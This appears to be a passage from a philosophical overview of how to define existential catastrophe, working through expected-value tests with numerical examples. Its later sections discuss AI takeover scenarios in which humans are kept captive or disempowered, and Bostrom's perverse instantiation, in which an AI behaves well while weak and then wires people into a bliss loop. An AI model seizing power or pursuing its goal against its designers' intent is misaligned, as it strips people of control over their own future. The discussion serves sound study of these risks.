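Nobody could be sure that an event met that definition until history was over. Suppose a dictatorship takes over the world and looks certain to last, but collapses after thirty years. Under this definition, the takeover was never an existential catastrophe. People at the time would still have been right to call it an existential *risk*, because it created a high chance of losing most of the future.

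A stranger result is that a trivial act can count as an existential catastrophe because of its distant effects. If you help someone across the road, you slightly change when they get home, and eventually which children are born. If this leads, a century later, to a permanent tyranny that wouldn't otherwise have existed, then helping that person was an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this a little odd but not obviously harmful, because it gives nobody a reason to stop helping people. As far as anyone could have known, refusing to help was just as likely to lead to tyranny.

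We could avoid the result by counting only the harm that is part of the event itself, as the deaths were part of the Boxing Day tsunami. But this would also rule out the standard examples, because most of the harm of a permanent tyranny happens long after the takeover, and extinction is so bad mainly because of the future it prevents. We could instead count only losses that someone could have predicted. Greaves argues that it is then simpler to define existential catastrophe in terms of expected value.

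### The test in symbols

The expected value of the future is the average value of all the ways it might go, weighted by how probable they are. An event *C* is an existential catastrophe if it lowers this average by more than a certain fraction of what immediate, painless extinction would cost:

E[V] − E_C[V] > α × (E[V] − E_X[V])

E[V] is the expected value as things stand, E_C[V] is the expected value if *C* happens, and E_X[V] is the expected value if humanity goes extinct immediately and painlessly. The fraction α sets how much has to be lost. Greaves suggests 90%, but thinks 50% would also be reasonable. She accepts this imprecision because the ordinary concept is vague in the same way.

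Cotton-Barratt and Ord had already proposed a shorter definition, the loss of "a large fraction of expected value". It doesn't mention extinction, which is a problem because the universe might contain a great deal of value that has nothing to do with us. If distant aliens enjoyed nearly all of that value, even human extinction would destroy only a tiny fraction of the total. Subtracting E_X[V] avoids this problem by removing the value that would exist without us.

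To put numbers into the test, we can set the value of extinction at 0 and the best achievable future at 1. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* defines such values using gambles. A wonderful future is more than twice as good as a mediocre one if a 50–50 gamble between the wonderful future and near-term extinction is better than a guarantee of the mediocre one. Likewise, a future worth 0.1 is as good as a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction.

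Suppose, for illustration, that the expected value of the future is now 0.6. Extinction would reduce it by 0.6. If α is 0.5, an event must reduce it by more than 0.3 to count as an existential catastrophe, leaving less than 0.3. If α is 0.9, the event must reduce it by more than 0.54, leaving less than 0.06.

### A dictatorship with a way out

Greaves describes a case called "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch". A totalitarian regime takes over the world, and its technology makes it very likely to last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1% chance that people will overthrow it. Let the future be worth 0.02 if the regime lasts, and 0.6 again if it falls. The expected value after the takeover is

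0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.0258

Humanity has lost about 0.574 out of 0.6, or 96%, so the takeover is an existential catastrophe at either threshold.

But the best future is still possible, since people might overthrow the regime next year and go on to achieve everything they could have achieved before. If humanity's "potential" meant the value of the best future that remains possible, the takeover wouldn't have reduced it. Greaves adds that on a strict view of possibility, perhaps nothing could reduce it, since even after extinction a quantum fluctuation might reassemble humanity atom by atom. Counting only realistic possibilities doesn't solve the problem, because a realistic possibility is one that is probable enough, and once probabilities matter there is no good reason to ignore the difference between a 1% chance of escape and a 90% chance.

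Cotton-Barratt and Ord raised a similar case against Bostrom's definition. The takeover seems to be an existential catastrophe, because we have the same reasons to prevent it as to prevent any other. But if people later escape and recover, it is odd to say that humanity's potential was permanently destroyed. A definition based on expected value lets us say that the takeover was a catastrophe when it happened and that the escape was a separate stroke of enormous good fortune.

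Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such good fortune an "existential eucatastrophe", after Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn near the end of a fairy tale. In the example, the escape would multiply the expected value of the future by 23. If the origin of life was unlikely, it may have been an earlier eucatastrophe.

They also say that if the hope of escape later disappeared, that would be a second existential catastrophe, because it would destroy most of the remaining value. This isn't true with the numbers above, since expected value would fall from 0.0258 to 0.02, a loss of only 22%. It would be true if life under the regime were worth much less, say 0.001. Losing the hope of escape would then destroy 86% of the remaining value, although the absolute loss would be only about a hundredth as large as the loss from the takeover. Because the test measures each loss as a share of the value humanity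 still has, losses of very different sizes can both count as existential catastrophes.

### Comfort without prospects

Suppose an event leaves humanity safe and comfortable but permanently confined, in a future worth 0.1. The loss is 0.5 out of 0.6, or 83%. That is an existential catastrophe if α is 0.5, but not if α is 0.9. Two people who agree about what will happen and how good it will be could therefore still disagree about whether it is an existential catastrophe.

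| What happens | Expected value afterwards | Loss | Existential at α = 0.5? | Existential at α = 0.9? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate, painless extinction | 0 | 100% | Yes | Yes |
| Dictatorship with a 1% chance of escape | 0.026 | 96% | Yes | Yes |
| Dictatorship with a 10% chance of escape | 0.078 | 87% | Yes | No |
| Dictatorship with a 50% chance of escape | 0.31 | 48% | No | No |
| Comfortable, permanent confinement | 0.1 | 83% | Yes | No |
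| A future as bad as today's prospects are good | −0.6 | 200% | Yes | Yes |

The loss in the last row is more than 100%, so the test, unlike a measure of lost potential, distinguishes extinction from something worse.

Common usage leans towards the higher threshold. *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of the argument in *Beyond Existential Risk*, describes an existential catastrophe as one that makes the future roughly as bad as extinction would. One commenter on it set the threshold at futures less than 10% as good as they would otherwise have been. The comfortable confinement keeps 17%, so it would not count as existential by that standard. A calculation in Forethought's *Better Futures* likewise treats humanity as having survived when the future is only 10% as good as it could be.

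This usage makes sense because people put existential catastrophes ahead of other disasters on the grounds that they are supposed to be comparable to extinction, and the comparison weakens as the threshold falls. But with α at 0.9, an event that destroyed five-sixths of what we had reason to hope for would not count as existential. *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* argues that terms like these began as rules of thumb and now draw people away from calculating expected value. The confined future is a fair example, since knowing that it loses 83% is more useful than knowing whether it counts as existential.

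### Finding out that it has already happened

An expected value depends on somebody's probabilities. Greaves prefers "evidential" probabilities, which measure how likely something is given a person's evidence. We might then try to detect an existential catastrophe by looking for a sudden fall in the expected value of the future as people's evidence changes.

An existential catastrophe can't be defined as a fall in people's expectations. If everyone dies, nobody is left whose expectations could fall. And if a regime became impossible to overthrow last year but people only find out today, their expectations will fall today, even though the catastrophe happened last year.

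Greaves illustrates the second problem with a case called "Secret lock-in". A dictatorship takes over the world, and a resistance movement hopes to bring it down. In fact powerful AI has made the regime permanent, but only its inner circle knows. The question is whether it would be an existential catastrophe for everyone else to discover the truth.

The answer depends on what we mean by supposing that they discover it. "Conditioning" means keeping only the possibilities in which the discovery happens and working out how likely everything else is among them. "Counterfactual imaging" means adding the discovery to each possibility and leaving everything before the discovery unchanged.

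Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that the regime is permanent, in which case the future is worth 0.02, and a 90% chance that it will fall, in which case the future is worth 0.6. The expected value is

0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.542

Then someone finds a document, and given this discovery, the regime is 99% likely to be permanent. The expected value drops by 95%, to 0.0258, so finding the document looks like an existential catastrophe.

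With imaging, we add the document to every possibility without changing whether the regime falls. The document is accurate if the regime is permanent, and misleading, perhaps a forgery, if the regime was going to fall. The chance that the regime is permanent remains 10%, so the discovery leaves the expected value at 0.542.

Greaves prefers imaging, because the discovery is evidence of a catastrophe and not the cause of one. In the same way, a positive test for a fatal disease is evidence of the disease but doesn't cause it. Decision theorists draw this distinction in Newcomb's problem, in which you can take either a closed box alone or both the box and a thousand dollars lying beside it. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the box only if it predicted that you would leave the thousand. Leaving the thousand is good evidence that the million is there, so conditioning favours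 leaving it. But your choice can't change what is in the box, so imaging favours taking both.

Getting this wrong in Secret lock-in might not lead to bad decisions. Greaves points out that people probably couldn't make the bad news less likely without also making good news less likely. But a discovery can itself cause harm. Suppose the resistance would lose heart on reading the document, so that a regime otherwise certain to fall would have only a 40% chance of falling. Imaging then gives an expected value of about 0.23, a loss of 58%. With α at 0.5, finding the document would be an existential catastrophe after all, which seems right because despair would have caused the loss.

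Using evidential probabilities has the awkward result that a catastrophe everyone already knows about doesn't count as existential. Suppose a regime became permanent in 2010 and people have known this ever since. Judged in 2023, the event makes no difference to the expected value of the future, because our evidence already includes it. Greaves suggests using the evidence people had before it happened, on which it was an existential catastrophe.

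The alternative, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord have in mind, is to use objective chances, which don't depend on what anyone knows. These would have to be more like the chance President Kennedy gave of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis, between one in three and even. They can't be the chances of fundamental physics, because if the laws of physics are deterministic, whatever happens always had a probability of 1. Greaves thinks chances like Kennedy's may well be real, but it is unclear whether psychology, political science or some other theory should supply them. She therefore uses probabilities based on evidence, while accepting that others might reasonably choose differently.

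### A century of torture

So far the test has no requirement for how long the loss must last. Greaves shows why this might matter with a case called "Short-lived astronomical suffering", which she admits is unrealistic. A powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century whose lives are nothing but torture. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 everything goes back to normal.

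If the future after 2200 is worth 0.6 and the sadist's victims have lives worth −0.6 in total, the sum is 0, the same as if humanity had gone extinct. Under the test, the sadist's actions would count as an existential catastrophe, even though humanity's prospects in 2201 are as good as ever.

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord draws the value of humanity at each moment as a curve over time, so that the area under the curve is the total value of the future. Extinction ends the curve. A permanent dictatorship keeps it close to zero. The sadist makes a deep, narrow trough, after which the curve returns to where it would have been. All three can reduce the area by the same amount.

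Greaves thinks we might want to leave out the trough, since in all the cases that worry people in practice, the loss lasts for the whole future. Her preferred definition is therefore "the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity". The sadist's damage is also permanent in one sense, because it will always be true that those people suffered. But she means that at any later date, a large fraction of the value of what is still to come is missing. This is true under a lasting dictatorship, but not in the sadist's world in 2201.

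A permanence condition can also exclude more ordinary disasters. Suppose civilization collapses into a dark age that lasts 10,000 years and has no value, then fully recovers. If humanity would otherwise have had a billion years of steady value, it loses one part in 100,000, which is far too little to be existential even without the condition. But if humanity had only 15,000 years left, it loses two-thirds of its future value. That loss is large enough to be existential when α is 0.5, so only the permanence condition excludes it.

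A catastrophe can count as permanent even if there is a small chance of recovering from it. Otherwise, the dictatorship with a 1% chance of escape wouldn't qualify. *Beyond Existential Risk* similarly defines lock-in as entering, or being drawn towards, a state that civilization is "extremely unlikely to ever leave", and Ord includes collapses that leave a remote chance of recovery.

The condition has a drawback for people who care most about preventing suffering. They may think the sadist's century is the worst thing that could happen, worse than extinction, yet it would no longer count as an existential catastrophe, though it would still be a suffering catastrophe. Greaves presents the condition as a way of focusing on realistic dangers, not as a claim that brief horrors matter less. Anyone who uses the definition to decide what to prevent would have to remember this purpose.

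### What if extinction isn't very bad?

The test compares every loss with the loss from extinction, so it works only if extinction would be very bad. Greaves assumes this for simplicity and acknowledges that the definitions fail otherwise.

They fail when the future's expected value is negative. Suppose someone expects the future to contain so much suffering that its expected value is −0.2, with extinction at 0. Extinction would then be a loss of −0.2, in other words a gain of 0.2. With α at 0.5, an event is an existential catastrophe if it lowers expected value by more than half of −0.2, which is −0.1. Stubbing your toe lowers it by slightly more than zero, which is more than −0.1, so it counts as an existential catastrophe, as does any improvement smaller than 0.1.

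This person need not have unusual values. *The Future Might Not Be So Great* questions whether we should expect the future to be good, and suggests paying more attention to "quality risks", which affect whether future individuals are happy or suffering. Someone who counts happiness and suffering equally, but expects more suffering than happiness, would get the same negative number.

Person-affecting views raise a different problem. On a simple person-affecting view, painless extinction harms the people now alive by taking away the rest of their lives, while people who would have been born later lose nothing. If eight billion people would each have had forty more good years, extinction takes away 320 billion years of good life. A war that killed 99% of them would take away about 99% as much, so it would count as existential at either threshold, even if the survivors rebuilt within a century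 and their descendants flourished for a billion years. Parfit thought such a war would be very much less bad than extinction.

More complicated person-affecting views may avoid this conclusion, though Greaves says only that it is less clear what they imply about extinction. Some philosophers also think extinction would be terrible for reasons unrelated to anyone's well-being, so they could keep the benchmark without adding up future lives.

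Those who can't keep this benchmark need another, and Greaves expects the right choice to depend on why they don't think extinction is very bad. For example, someone might welcome human extinction because of what we do to other animals. Suppose future human lives are worth 0.6 in themselves, but the harm we do to animals is worth −0.8, for a total of −0.2. This person could use the value of the human lives alone as the benchmark. An event would then have to cause a loss greater than 0.3 or 0.54, depending on α, to qualify. A stubbed toe would no longer count, but a cruel enough world dictatorship would.

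According to *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, people who study suffering risks used to compare the suffering in an outcome with all the suffering on Earth so far. They now compare it with the suffering we should expect in the future, partly because the old definition could include a galaxy-wide utopia whose inhabitants still had occasional headaches. A similar comparison might suit someone who thinks only suffering matters but wants a concept of existential catastrophe.

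A new benchmark won't make everyone agree on which futures count as existential catastrophes, because some futures that most people would consider excellent could count as catastrophes on other views. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* notes that on a sufficiently suffering-focused view, anything short of almost completely eliminating suffering might count as an existential catastrophe.

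### Is there anything more to potential?

Ord understands humanity's potential in terms of all the futures still open to us, and deliberately doesn't say how those futures combine to determine how much potential we have. The narrow escape hatch shows that our potential can't be the value of the best one. Greaves considers another possibility Ord mentions, the expected value of the future assuming humanity does the best it can.

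Defining humanity's potential as what it could achieve if everyone did the best they could gives the wrong result for a permanent dictatorship. The definition has some appeal, because we often say that people have potential even if we doubt that they will use it. But if everyone did the best they could, the dictator would hand over power tomorrow, so by this definition the takeover has destroyed very little. It is a catastrophe because we don't expect the dictator to behave well. We could exclude the dictator from "humanity" and ask only what the other people could achieve, but then we would need a rule for deciding whose choices count in every other case.

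Greaves concludes that potential, properly understood, is just expected value, and that it would be less confusing to use that term in the definition.

Yet when our prospects are already poor, it seems an event could destroy most of our potential while reducing expected value only slightly. Suppose there are two possible futures, a great one worth 1 and a confined one worth 0.1, and some event makes the confined one certain.

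- If the great future had a 95% chance, expected value falls from 0.955 to 0.1, a loss of 90%.
- If it had a 50% chance, expected value falls from 0.55 to 0.1, a loss of 82%.
- If it had a 5% chance, expected value falls from 0.145 to 0.1, a loss of 31%.

The same event closes off the same great future each time, but in the last case it isn't an existential catastrophe even when α is 0.5. Greaves accepts this kind of result. When the great future is already very unlikely, missing it is close to the status quo, and reaching it would be a eucatastrophe.

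Cotton-Barratt and Ord observe that Bostrom's definition compares our future with the most optimistic one we could reach, so failing to reach it counts as a catastrophe. They find it more natural to talk about events than about things that never happen. For example, if life never arises on a planet where it might have, we would hardly call the planet's billions of lifeless years one long existential catastrophe.

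Expected value is the better guide for someone deciding what to do, because it measures how much difference an action makes. But it can miss a slow decline when used to describe history. Suppose humanity's prospects fall by a third in each of four successive decades, from 0.6 to 0.4, 0.27, 0.18 and 0.12. Humanity loses less than half of its remaining prospects in any one decade, but 80% over the forty years. With α at 0.5, whether an existential catastrophe has happened depends on whether we count the forty years as one event or four. Gradual disempowerment could follow this pattern.

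All of these definitions except those based on extinction require judgments about value. Cotton-Barratt and Ord have suggested to Greaves that a purely descriptive definition might have advantages. Scientists often avoid terms that imply a value judgment, so they might find such a definition easier to work with. It would also suit Cremer and Kemp, who want extinction risk studied on its own.

Greaves doubts that a descriptive definition would do much to settle disagreements. People with different values could then agree on which events were existential catastrophes, but they would disagree about how bad those events were, instead of disagreeing about which events were bad enough to qualify. Scientists could also keep the evaluative concept, use it to choose what to study, such as how AI might make a regime permanent, and then study it without making further value judgments.

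She does see some use in adding descriptive conditions, such as permanence, irreversibility or a cause in badly managed technology. These direct attention to the cases that matter most in practice, but they make the definition less simple and narrow the range of cases it covers. The choice of conditions also depends on the beliefs of whoever makes it. For example, "a world government that nobody can remove" is a fairly clear description, and people with very different values could agree on whether one existed. Someone who expected any such government to be a tyranny might define existential catastrophe this way, but someone who thought that only a permanent government could prevent a worse disaster would not.

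## Which category does a future of humans kept by AI belong to?

A world government that nobody can remove could also be an AI. In several of the twelve futures in Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, which Conn summarizes, people live under an AI, but their lives differ widely. In "Zookeeper", an all-powerful AI keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals. In "Benevolent Dictator", everybody knows that the AI runs society and enforces strict rules, but most people approve. In "Protector God", the AI makes people as happy as it can while letting them feel in control, and it hides so well that many doubt it exists. In "Gatekeeper", the AI interferes only enough to stop anyone from building another superintelligence, but this holds technology back forever.

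These summaries describe how people feel about the AI and how much they know about it. To classify the futures, we would also need to know what the AI does with the rest of the universe and whether people could ever get rid of it.

The panda case in *Beyond Existential Risk* is more specific about the rest of the universe, because the AI that conserves humans also "creates a future of near zero value". Since the case assumes a nearly worthless future, it doesn't show that living under an AI's care is itself a catastrophe.

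### Four versions of the outcome

Four imaginary futures help to separate these issues:

- (a) **The barren zoo.** An AI holds a million people in captivity. Its machines spread through the galaxy, but they feel nothing and make nothing of value.
- (b) **The zoo with successors.** The same million people live in the same captivity, but the machines are conscious, and enormous numbers of them lead wonderful lives.
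- (c) **The free reserve.** People keep the Earth, live comfortably and run their own affairs. They have no say over anything beyond the Earth, where the machines are as worthless as those around the barren zoo.
- (d) **The revocable guardianship.** An AI runs the world for people's benefit, and people can dismiss it whenever they like.

Nobody can ever undo the two zoos or the free reserve.

People lose different things in these futures. Bales distinguishes three kinds of loss in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. "Domination" means someone has illegitimate power over you. "Incapacitation" means you can no longer build a good life for yourself, with food, shelter, friends and something meaningful to do. "Disenfranchisement" means humans no longer influence the decisions that shape civilization.

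Captives in either zoo are disenfranchised, incapacitated and dominated. People in the free reserve are disenfranchised but not incapacitated, and they are dominated only if the machines could interfere on Earth. The guardian AI also has power over people, but Bales points out that power over others doesn't always disempower them. For example, a basketball coach decides how the players train and who plays where, but does so with their consent and for their benefit.

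The schemes classify the four futures as follows.

| Future | Bostrom's 2002 scheme | Bostrom's 2013 scheme | Ord | *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barren zoo | Crunch, because people never become posthuman; shriek, if the machines count as posthuman | Permanent stagnation for *Homo sapiens*; flawed realization for intelligent life from Earth, because mature machines achieve nothing of value | Unrecoverable dystopia; unrecoverable collapse, if the captives have no civilization | Permanent disempowerment; also irreversible collapse, if the captives could never rebuild a civilization |
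| Zoo with successors | Crunch, because people never become posthuman; no catastrophe, if the machines count as posthuman | Permanent stagnation for *Homo sapiens*; no catastrophe for intelligent life from Earth, because it is mature and flourishing | Same as the barren zoo for humans alone; no catastrophe, if the machines count as part of humanity | Permanent disempowerment, unless the machines' success fulfils humanity's potential |
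| Free reserve | Crunch, if people can't become posthuman and the machines don't count; otherwise shriek, because so little of what was possible remains | Permanent stagnation for *Homo sapiens*, if people can't reach maturity; otherwise flawed realization | Unclear, because life is pleasant but most of humanity's potential is gone | Permanent disempowerment, despite the prosperity |
| Revocable guardianship | No catastrophe, because people can still become posthuman | No catastrophe, because humanity can still reach maturity with good prospects | No catastrophe, because nothing is locked in | No catastrophe, because people can take back control |

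### Whose future are we classifying?

The barren zoo can fall into two classes in each of Bostrom's schemes, depending on whether we follow *Homo sapiens* or all intelligent life from Earth. The captives will never become posthuman or reach technological maturity, so for *Homo sapiens* the outcome is a crunch in Bostrom's 2002 terms and permanent stagnation in his 2013 terms. The machines outside the zoo have all the technology they could need but do nothing worthwhile with it, so for intelligent life from Earth the outcome is a shriek in the 2002 scheme and a flawed realization in the 2013 one.

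The 2013 definitions are about intelligent life from Earth, so flawed realization fits them more literally. The 2002 definitions leave the choice open because they don't specify whether machines can be posthuman. The Gatekeeper world is similarly ambiguous because its people have stagnated while the AI that holds them back might be technologically mature.

For the barren zoo, this choice affects only the label, since the outcome is an existential catastrophe on either reading. For the zoo with successors, it determines whether an existential catastrophe has happened at all. One has happened if the definition concerns *Homo sapiens*, because a million humans are imprisoned with no way out. If it concerns all intelligent life from Earth, the outcome is not an existential catastrophe, because that life has built a magnificent civilization, even though it treats a million of its members badly.

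Comparing the zoo with successors to a future in which AI kills everyone makes the second view harder to dismiss. On the literal reading of the 2013 scheme, an AI that killed all humans and then created a flourishing civilization might not have caused an existential catastrophe. The zoo with successors is the same future, except that a million humans survive. If their lives are worth living, it would be strange if their survival made the outcome an existential catastrophe. People who think the zoo with successors is obviously an existential catastrophe should therefore probably also reject that conclusion about the AI that kills everyone.

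Ord's classes are also hard to apply here because a dystopia, in his sense, has an intact civilization. The captives might have no laws, trade or institutions of their own, since the AI feeds and houses them. In that case, the only civilization belongs to the machines, and the humans' situation is closer to a collapse. Ord also defines humanity to include any new kinds of moral agents that we give rise to. This could include the conscious successors, whose civilization is not a dystopia.

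A zoo could also be an undesired, enforced or desired dystopia in Ord's terms, depending on whose wishes count. If only people count, the Zookeeper world is undesired, because nobody in it wants it. If the AI counts too, one powerful actor is enforcing the arrangement on everyone else, which seems the best description. In a zoo with successors, if every machine counts and the machines like the arrangement, most actors desire it, so the dystopia would be "desired" even though every captive hates it.

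*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* avoids most of these problems by classifying futures according to human influence over civilization's long-term direction. Humans permanently lack that influence in the two zoos and the free reserve, so all three count as permanent disempowerment. This classification is clear, but it groups miserable captives with people who live well and govern themselves.

The three questions behind the Sienickis' classes separate these cases better than the class itself does. The captives survive but have little else, while the people of the free reserve also have a working civilization but no influence beyond the Earth. The Sienickis consider disempowerment an existential catastrophe only if it drastically curtails humanity's potential, so for the zoo with successors we again have to decide whether the machines count toward that potential.

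### Could the machines' success make up for ours?

Greaves thinks that large numbers of beings having high well-being throughout the long future matters a little more fundamentally than which species survives. The zoo with successors satisfies this condition. Even if each of the million captives loses as much as a person can lose, the machines might outnumber them by many trillions to one. We can condemn the way the AI treats the captives and still think that the future as a whole has gone extremely well.

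The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose definition of power Bales adopts, seems to disagree. He gives a 95% probability that the permanent and unintended disempowerment of nearly all humans would be an existential catastrophe, though he says he hasn't thought about this very much. But by an existential catastrophe he means, roughly, a drastic reduction in the value of the futures civilization could realistically reach, so his claim is mainly a prediction that machines that seized power would use it badly.

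Carlsmith considers several reasons to expect something better. One is that all sufficiently intelligent beings might end up with the same goals, because those goals are objectively right. He finds this unconvincing, because if we programmed an AI to lose at chess and then made it more intelligent, it would find cleverer ways to lose rather than discover that it ought to win.

Intelligent agents might also learn to cooperate because they benefit from it. Carlsmith thinks this is harder to assess, but notes that intelligent humans have committed many atrocities. How much an agent gains from cooperating also depends on how much power the others have, and captives have almost none. The machines might also turn out to be conscious and happy, or to share some of our values.

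We can compare the two positions using expected value. Suppose the expected value of the future is 0.6 before an AI takes over, where extinction is worth 0 and the best achievable future is worth 1. Let the zoo with successors be worth 0.9 and the barren zoo 0. If *p* is the chance that the machines flourish, the expected value after the takeover is

0.9*p*

If *p* is 10%, this comes to 0.09, so the takeover destroys 85% of the future's expected value. The takeover would destroy less than half of that value only if *p* were above one in three, and none of it only if *p* were at least two in three. Someone could therefore agree both with Greaves that the zoo with successors is a good future and with Carlsmith that the takeover would be an existential catastrophe. Their disagreement would have to be about *p*, or about how much human control matters for its own sake.

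The result also depends on whether *p* measures our evidence or an objective chance. If the AI's design already guaranteed that its machines would flourish, but nobody knew this, the takeover would be an existential catastrophe relative to our evidence but not relative to the objective chances.

People in the zoos might never find out whether their keepers were conscious, because their own lives would be the same either way. Machines that felt nothing could still write poetry and talk about their feelings. Carlsmith thinks we have very little idea how to identify which artificial systems deserve moral concern. If so, even the AI's designers might be unable to tell whether they were about to create worthy successors or fill the universe with machines that felt nothing.

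This gives us a reason to care about how a transfer of power happens. Carlsmith limits his claim to *unintended* disempowerment because he thinks sharing power with AIs, especially conscious and cooperative ones, may eventually be the right thing to do. He doesn't think humans have a deep right to power over the AIs they build, and he thinks some AIs might have legitimate claims to political rights. But he wants humanity to choose such a future deliberately and with full knowledge.

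Suppose one humanity spends two centuries studying machine consciousness, then decides to give the stars to conscious machines and keep only the Earth. Another loses a war with its machines and is also left with only the Earth. If the machines flourish equally in both worlds, the two futures contain the same well-being from then on. But the first humanity made a much better decision than the second, because it had good evidence about what the machines would do. This difference is lost when futures are classified only by their outcomes.

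### Does losing control matter in itself?

Some philosophers would object to an AI ruler even if everyone lived well. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) starts from AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's remark that, if we are lucky, intelligent computers "might decide to keep us as pets". Sparrow argues that we shouldn't want to be pets, however kind our owners are.

The argument uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, under which you are unfree if someone has the power to interfere in your choices without regard for your interests, even if they never use it. A slave with a gentle master may spend every day as he likes, but only because the master allows it. Sparrow thinks a superintelligent AI would have the same kind of power over us. The Benevolent Dictator would therefore make people unfree despite being popular, and so would the Protector God, though many of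 its subjects wouldn't know it existed.

On this view, a guardianship is truly revocable only if something limits what the AI can do. Suppose people vote every ten years on whether to dismiss the AI. If it could ignore the result, people would keep their freedom only because it chose to obey, and Sparrow should say that they are still its pets. One possibility, which Bales mentions, is that a group of AIs builds institutions that restrict its members' power over humans. Some AIs might then protect people from the others, although people would still depend on the protectors.

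One objection is that the argument applies too widely. If mere power to interfere makes people unfree, an all-powerful God would make everyone unfree, however good he was. Many believers don't regard this as a misfortune. They might reply that a perfectly good God would never disregard their interests, but someone could say the same of a perfectly friendly AI. Perhaps some losses of freedom aren't bad, or perhaps we object to an AI ruler mainly because we don't trust it.

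Even if Sparrow is right that we would be unfree, that wouldn't necessarily be an existential catastrophe. In a world that combines the free reserve with the flourishing machines, people live well and govern themselves on Earth, conscious machines live well everywhere else, and only human influence over the wider future is missing. This world would have lost most of the possible value only if human influence were worth more than everything that remains.

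Greaves allows for such a view, since she accepts that a large enough loss of something other than well-being could count. But it is hard to defend by appealing to autonomy in general, because the machines in this world are autonomous too. If self-government is valuable for every conscious being, then putting humans back in charge of the galaxy would deprive far more minds of it than would gain it. The view also needs the claim that *human* self-government has special importance. Someone might accept this out of loyalty to humanity, as people sometimes care more about their own country's independence than about a foreign country's.

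Autonomy gives a better argument about the original free reserve, where the machines have no moral value. Anyone who judges outcomes by adding up lives will already call this a catastrophe, because humanity has kept one planet and lost the rest of the reachable universe. People who find a comfortable Earth good enough could still object that their descendants will never be allowed anything more. For anyone who aspired to leave, the reserve could be a terminal harm in Bostrom's sense, like a life sentence.

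But the people of the free reserve have much more than prisoners do. They are more like citizens of a small country with no influence over its powerful neighbours, and such citizens can have excellent lives. The comparison with prison also depends on what people aspire to. If the AI brought up children who had no interest in the stars, those children would have lost nothing they wanted, although they would live under the same limits. Under a test based on aspirations, the reserve could then be terminal for the first generation and harmless for the tenth.

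The free reserve might also be less safe than it sounds. Bales observes that humanity now has some protection against extinction because people who care whether humanity survives make many important decisions. Disenfranchisement would remove that protection. Carlsmith similarly doubts that humans could share power for long with AIs that had already seized some of it, since AIs with long-term goals would still have reasons to seek more. Humans in a reserve that depended on the AIs' tolerance might therefore eventually go extinct.

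A revocable guardianship could become irrevocable in less obvious ways. People might keep their legal right to dismiss the AI but forget how to run farms, hospitals and power stations without it. The AI might also influence what they believed and wanted, so that no majority ever voted against it. Under the Protector God, people couldn't dismiss the AI because they wouldn't know it ruled them.

Small risks of this kind accumulate. If there were a 1% chance each decade that people permanently lost the ability to dismiss the AI, the chance that they still had it after a thousand years would be

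0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

People might not notice when they lost the ability to leave, since daily life could continue unchanged. To tell whether they were still in a guardianship or already in a zoo, they would have to know what would happen if they tried to leave. They could learn very little about this from the AI's popularity.

### Would an AI keep humans at all?

The main reason to expect survivors is that an AI could keep people alive while giving up very little. In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt argued in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that an AI's industrial expansion would kill everyone unless the AI had some motive to keep people alive, so much depends on whether a small motive would be enough. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* guesses that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, and that keeping the Earth habitable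 might delay it by about a month. Ord estimates that each year of delay loses about one part in five billion of the reachable universe, so a month would lose about one part in sixty billion. Even a very weak preference for human survival could outweigh these losses, whether from kindness or from curiosity about the species that built the first AIs. An AI might also find us useful. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* points out that humans could wipe out bees but protect them because they pollinate our crops.

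Each of these reasons has a weakness. An AI that cared nothing for humans would have no reason to give up even a tiny amount of resources for them, and an AI racing against rivals might be unable to accept a month's delay. If AI protected us only because it needed us, as we need bees, we would lose that protection once machines could do everything that people can do, which might be soon. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, replies to Greenblatt that people would fight back, and therefore expects either relatively few deaths or complete extinction. Fear of retaliation helps to keep peace between countries, but *AI Survival Stories* notes that this requires roughly comparable power, which humans might not have against a superintelligence. The commenter who thinks keeping humans alive would take so few resources still gives about a 50% chance that a takeover would kill billions. An AI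 that did care about people might not care about them in the way they would want. Greenblatt includes the possibility that it would alter people so much, without their informed consent, that it had effectively killed them.

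## Which category does a future of engineered pleasure belong to?

One way to alter people that much would be to give them nothing but pleasure. The idea goes back to experiments on rats with electrodes in their pleasure centres, which James Olds and Peter Milner first described in 1954. A rat that keeps pressing the button clearly wants more of the current, but it may not enjoy it much, just as people can crave things that give them little pleasure. If our brains worked the same way, an AI could put electrodes in everyone's head and produce more craving than bliss. We will assume that the pleasure is real, to keep to the question of value.

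### Getting exactly what we asked for

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) considers a programmer who tries to control an AI by giving it a worthwhile final goal, such as human happiness. The danger is "perverse instantiation", in which the AI satisfies its goal in a way its programmers never intended (EA Forum, *Perverse instantiation*).

An article from the IEET, a technology think tank, describes Bostrom's examples. If the goal is to make us smile, the AI paralyses our faces into grins, because this is more efficient than amusing us. If the programmers forbid it to touch our facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If they ask for happiness instead, it puts electrodes in our pleasure centres and leaves us in a permanent "bliss loop". It might also upload our minds to computers and give them the digital equivalent of a drug.

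Early tests might not reveal the problem. In another of Bostrom's examples, an AI's goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. While it is weak, the best it can do is give helpful answers, behave charmingly and earn money, which is just what the sponsor hoped to see. Its behaviour changes only once it can perform brain surgery.

An AI could know that nobody meant it to do this and still do it, because knowing what someone meant is different from caring about it. We know that evolution gave us sexual desire because it led to children, and we use contraception anyway. People often object that an AI clever enough to do this would know what people meant. The objection is more convincing if the AI's goal is to do what people intend, though its designers would then have to make sure it had that goal.

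*Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the book, lists perverse instantiation as a "malignant" failure, which it defines as one that involves human extinction. The bliss loop can't belong in that class, because the people in it are alive.

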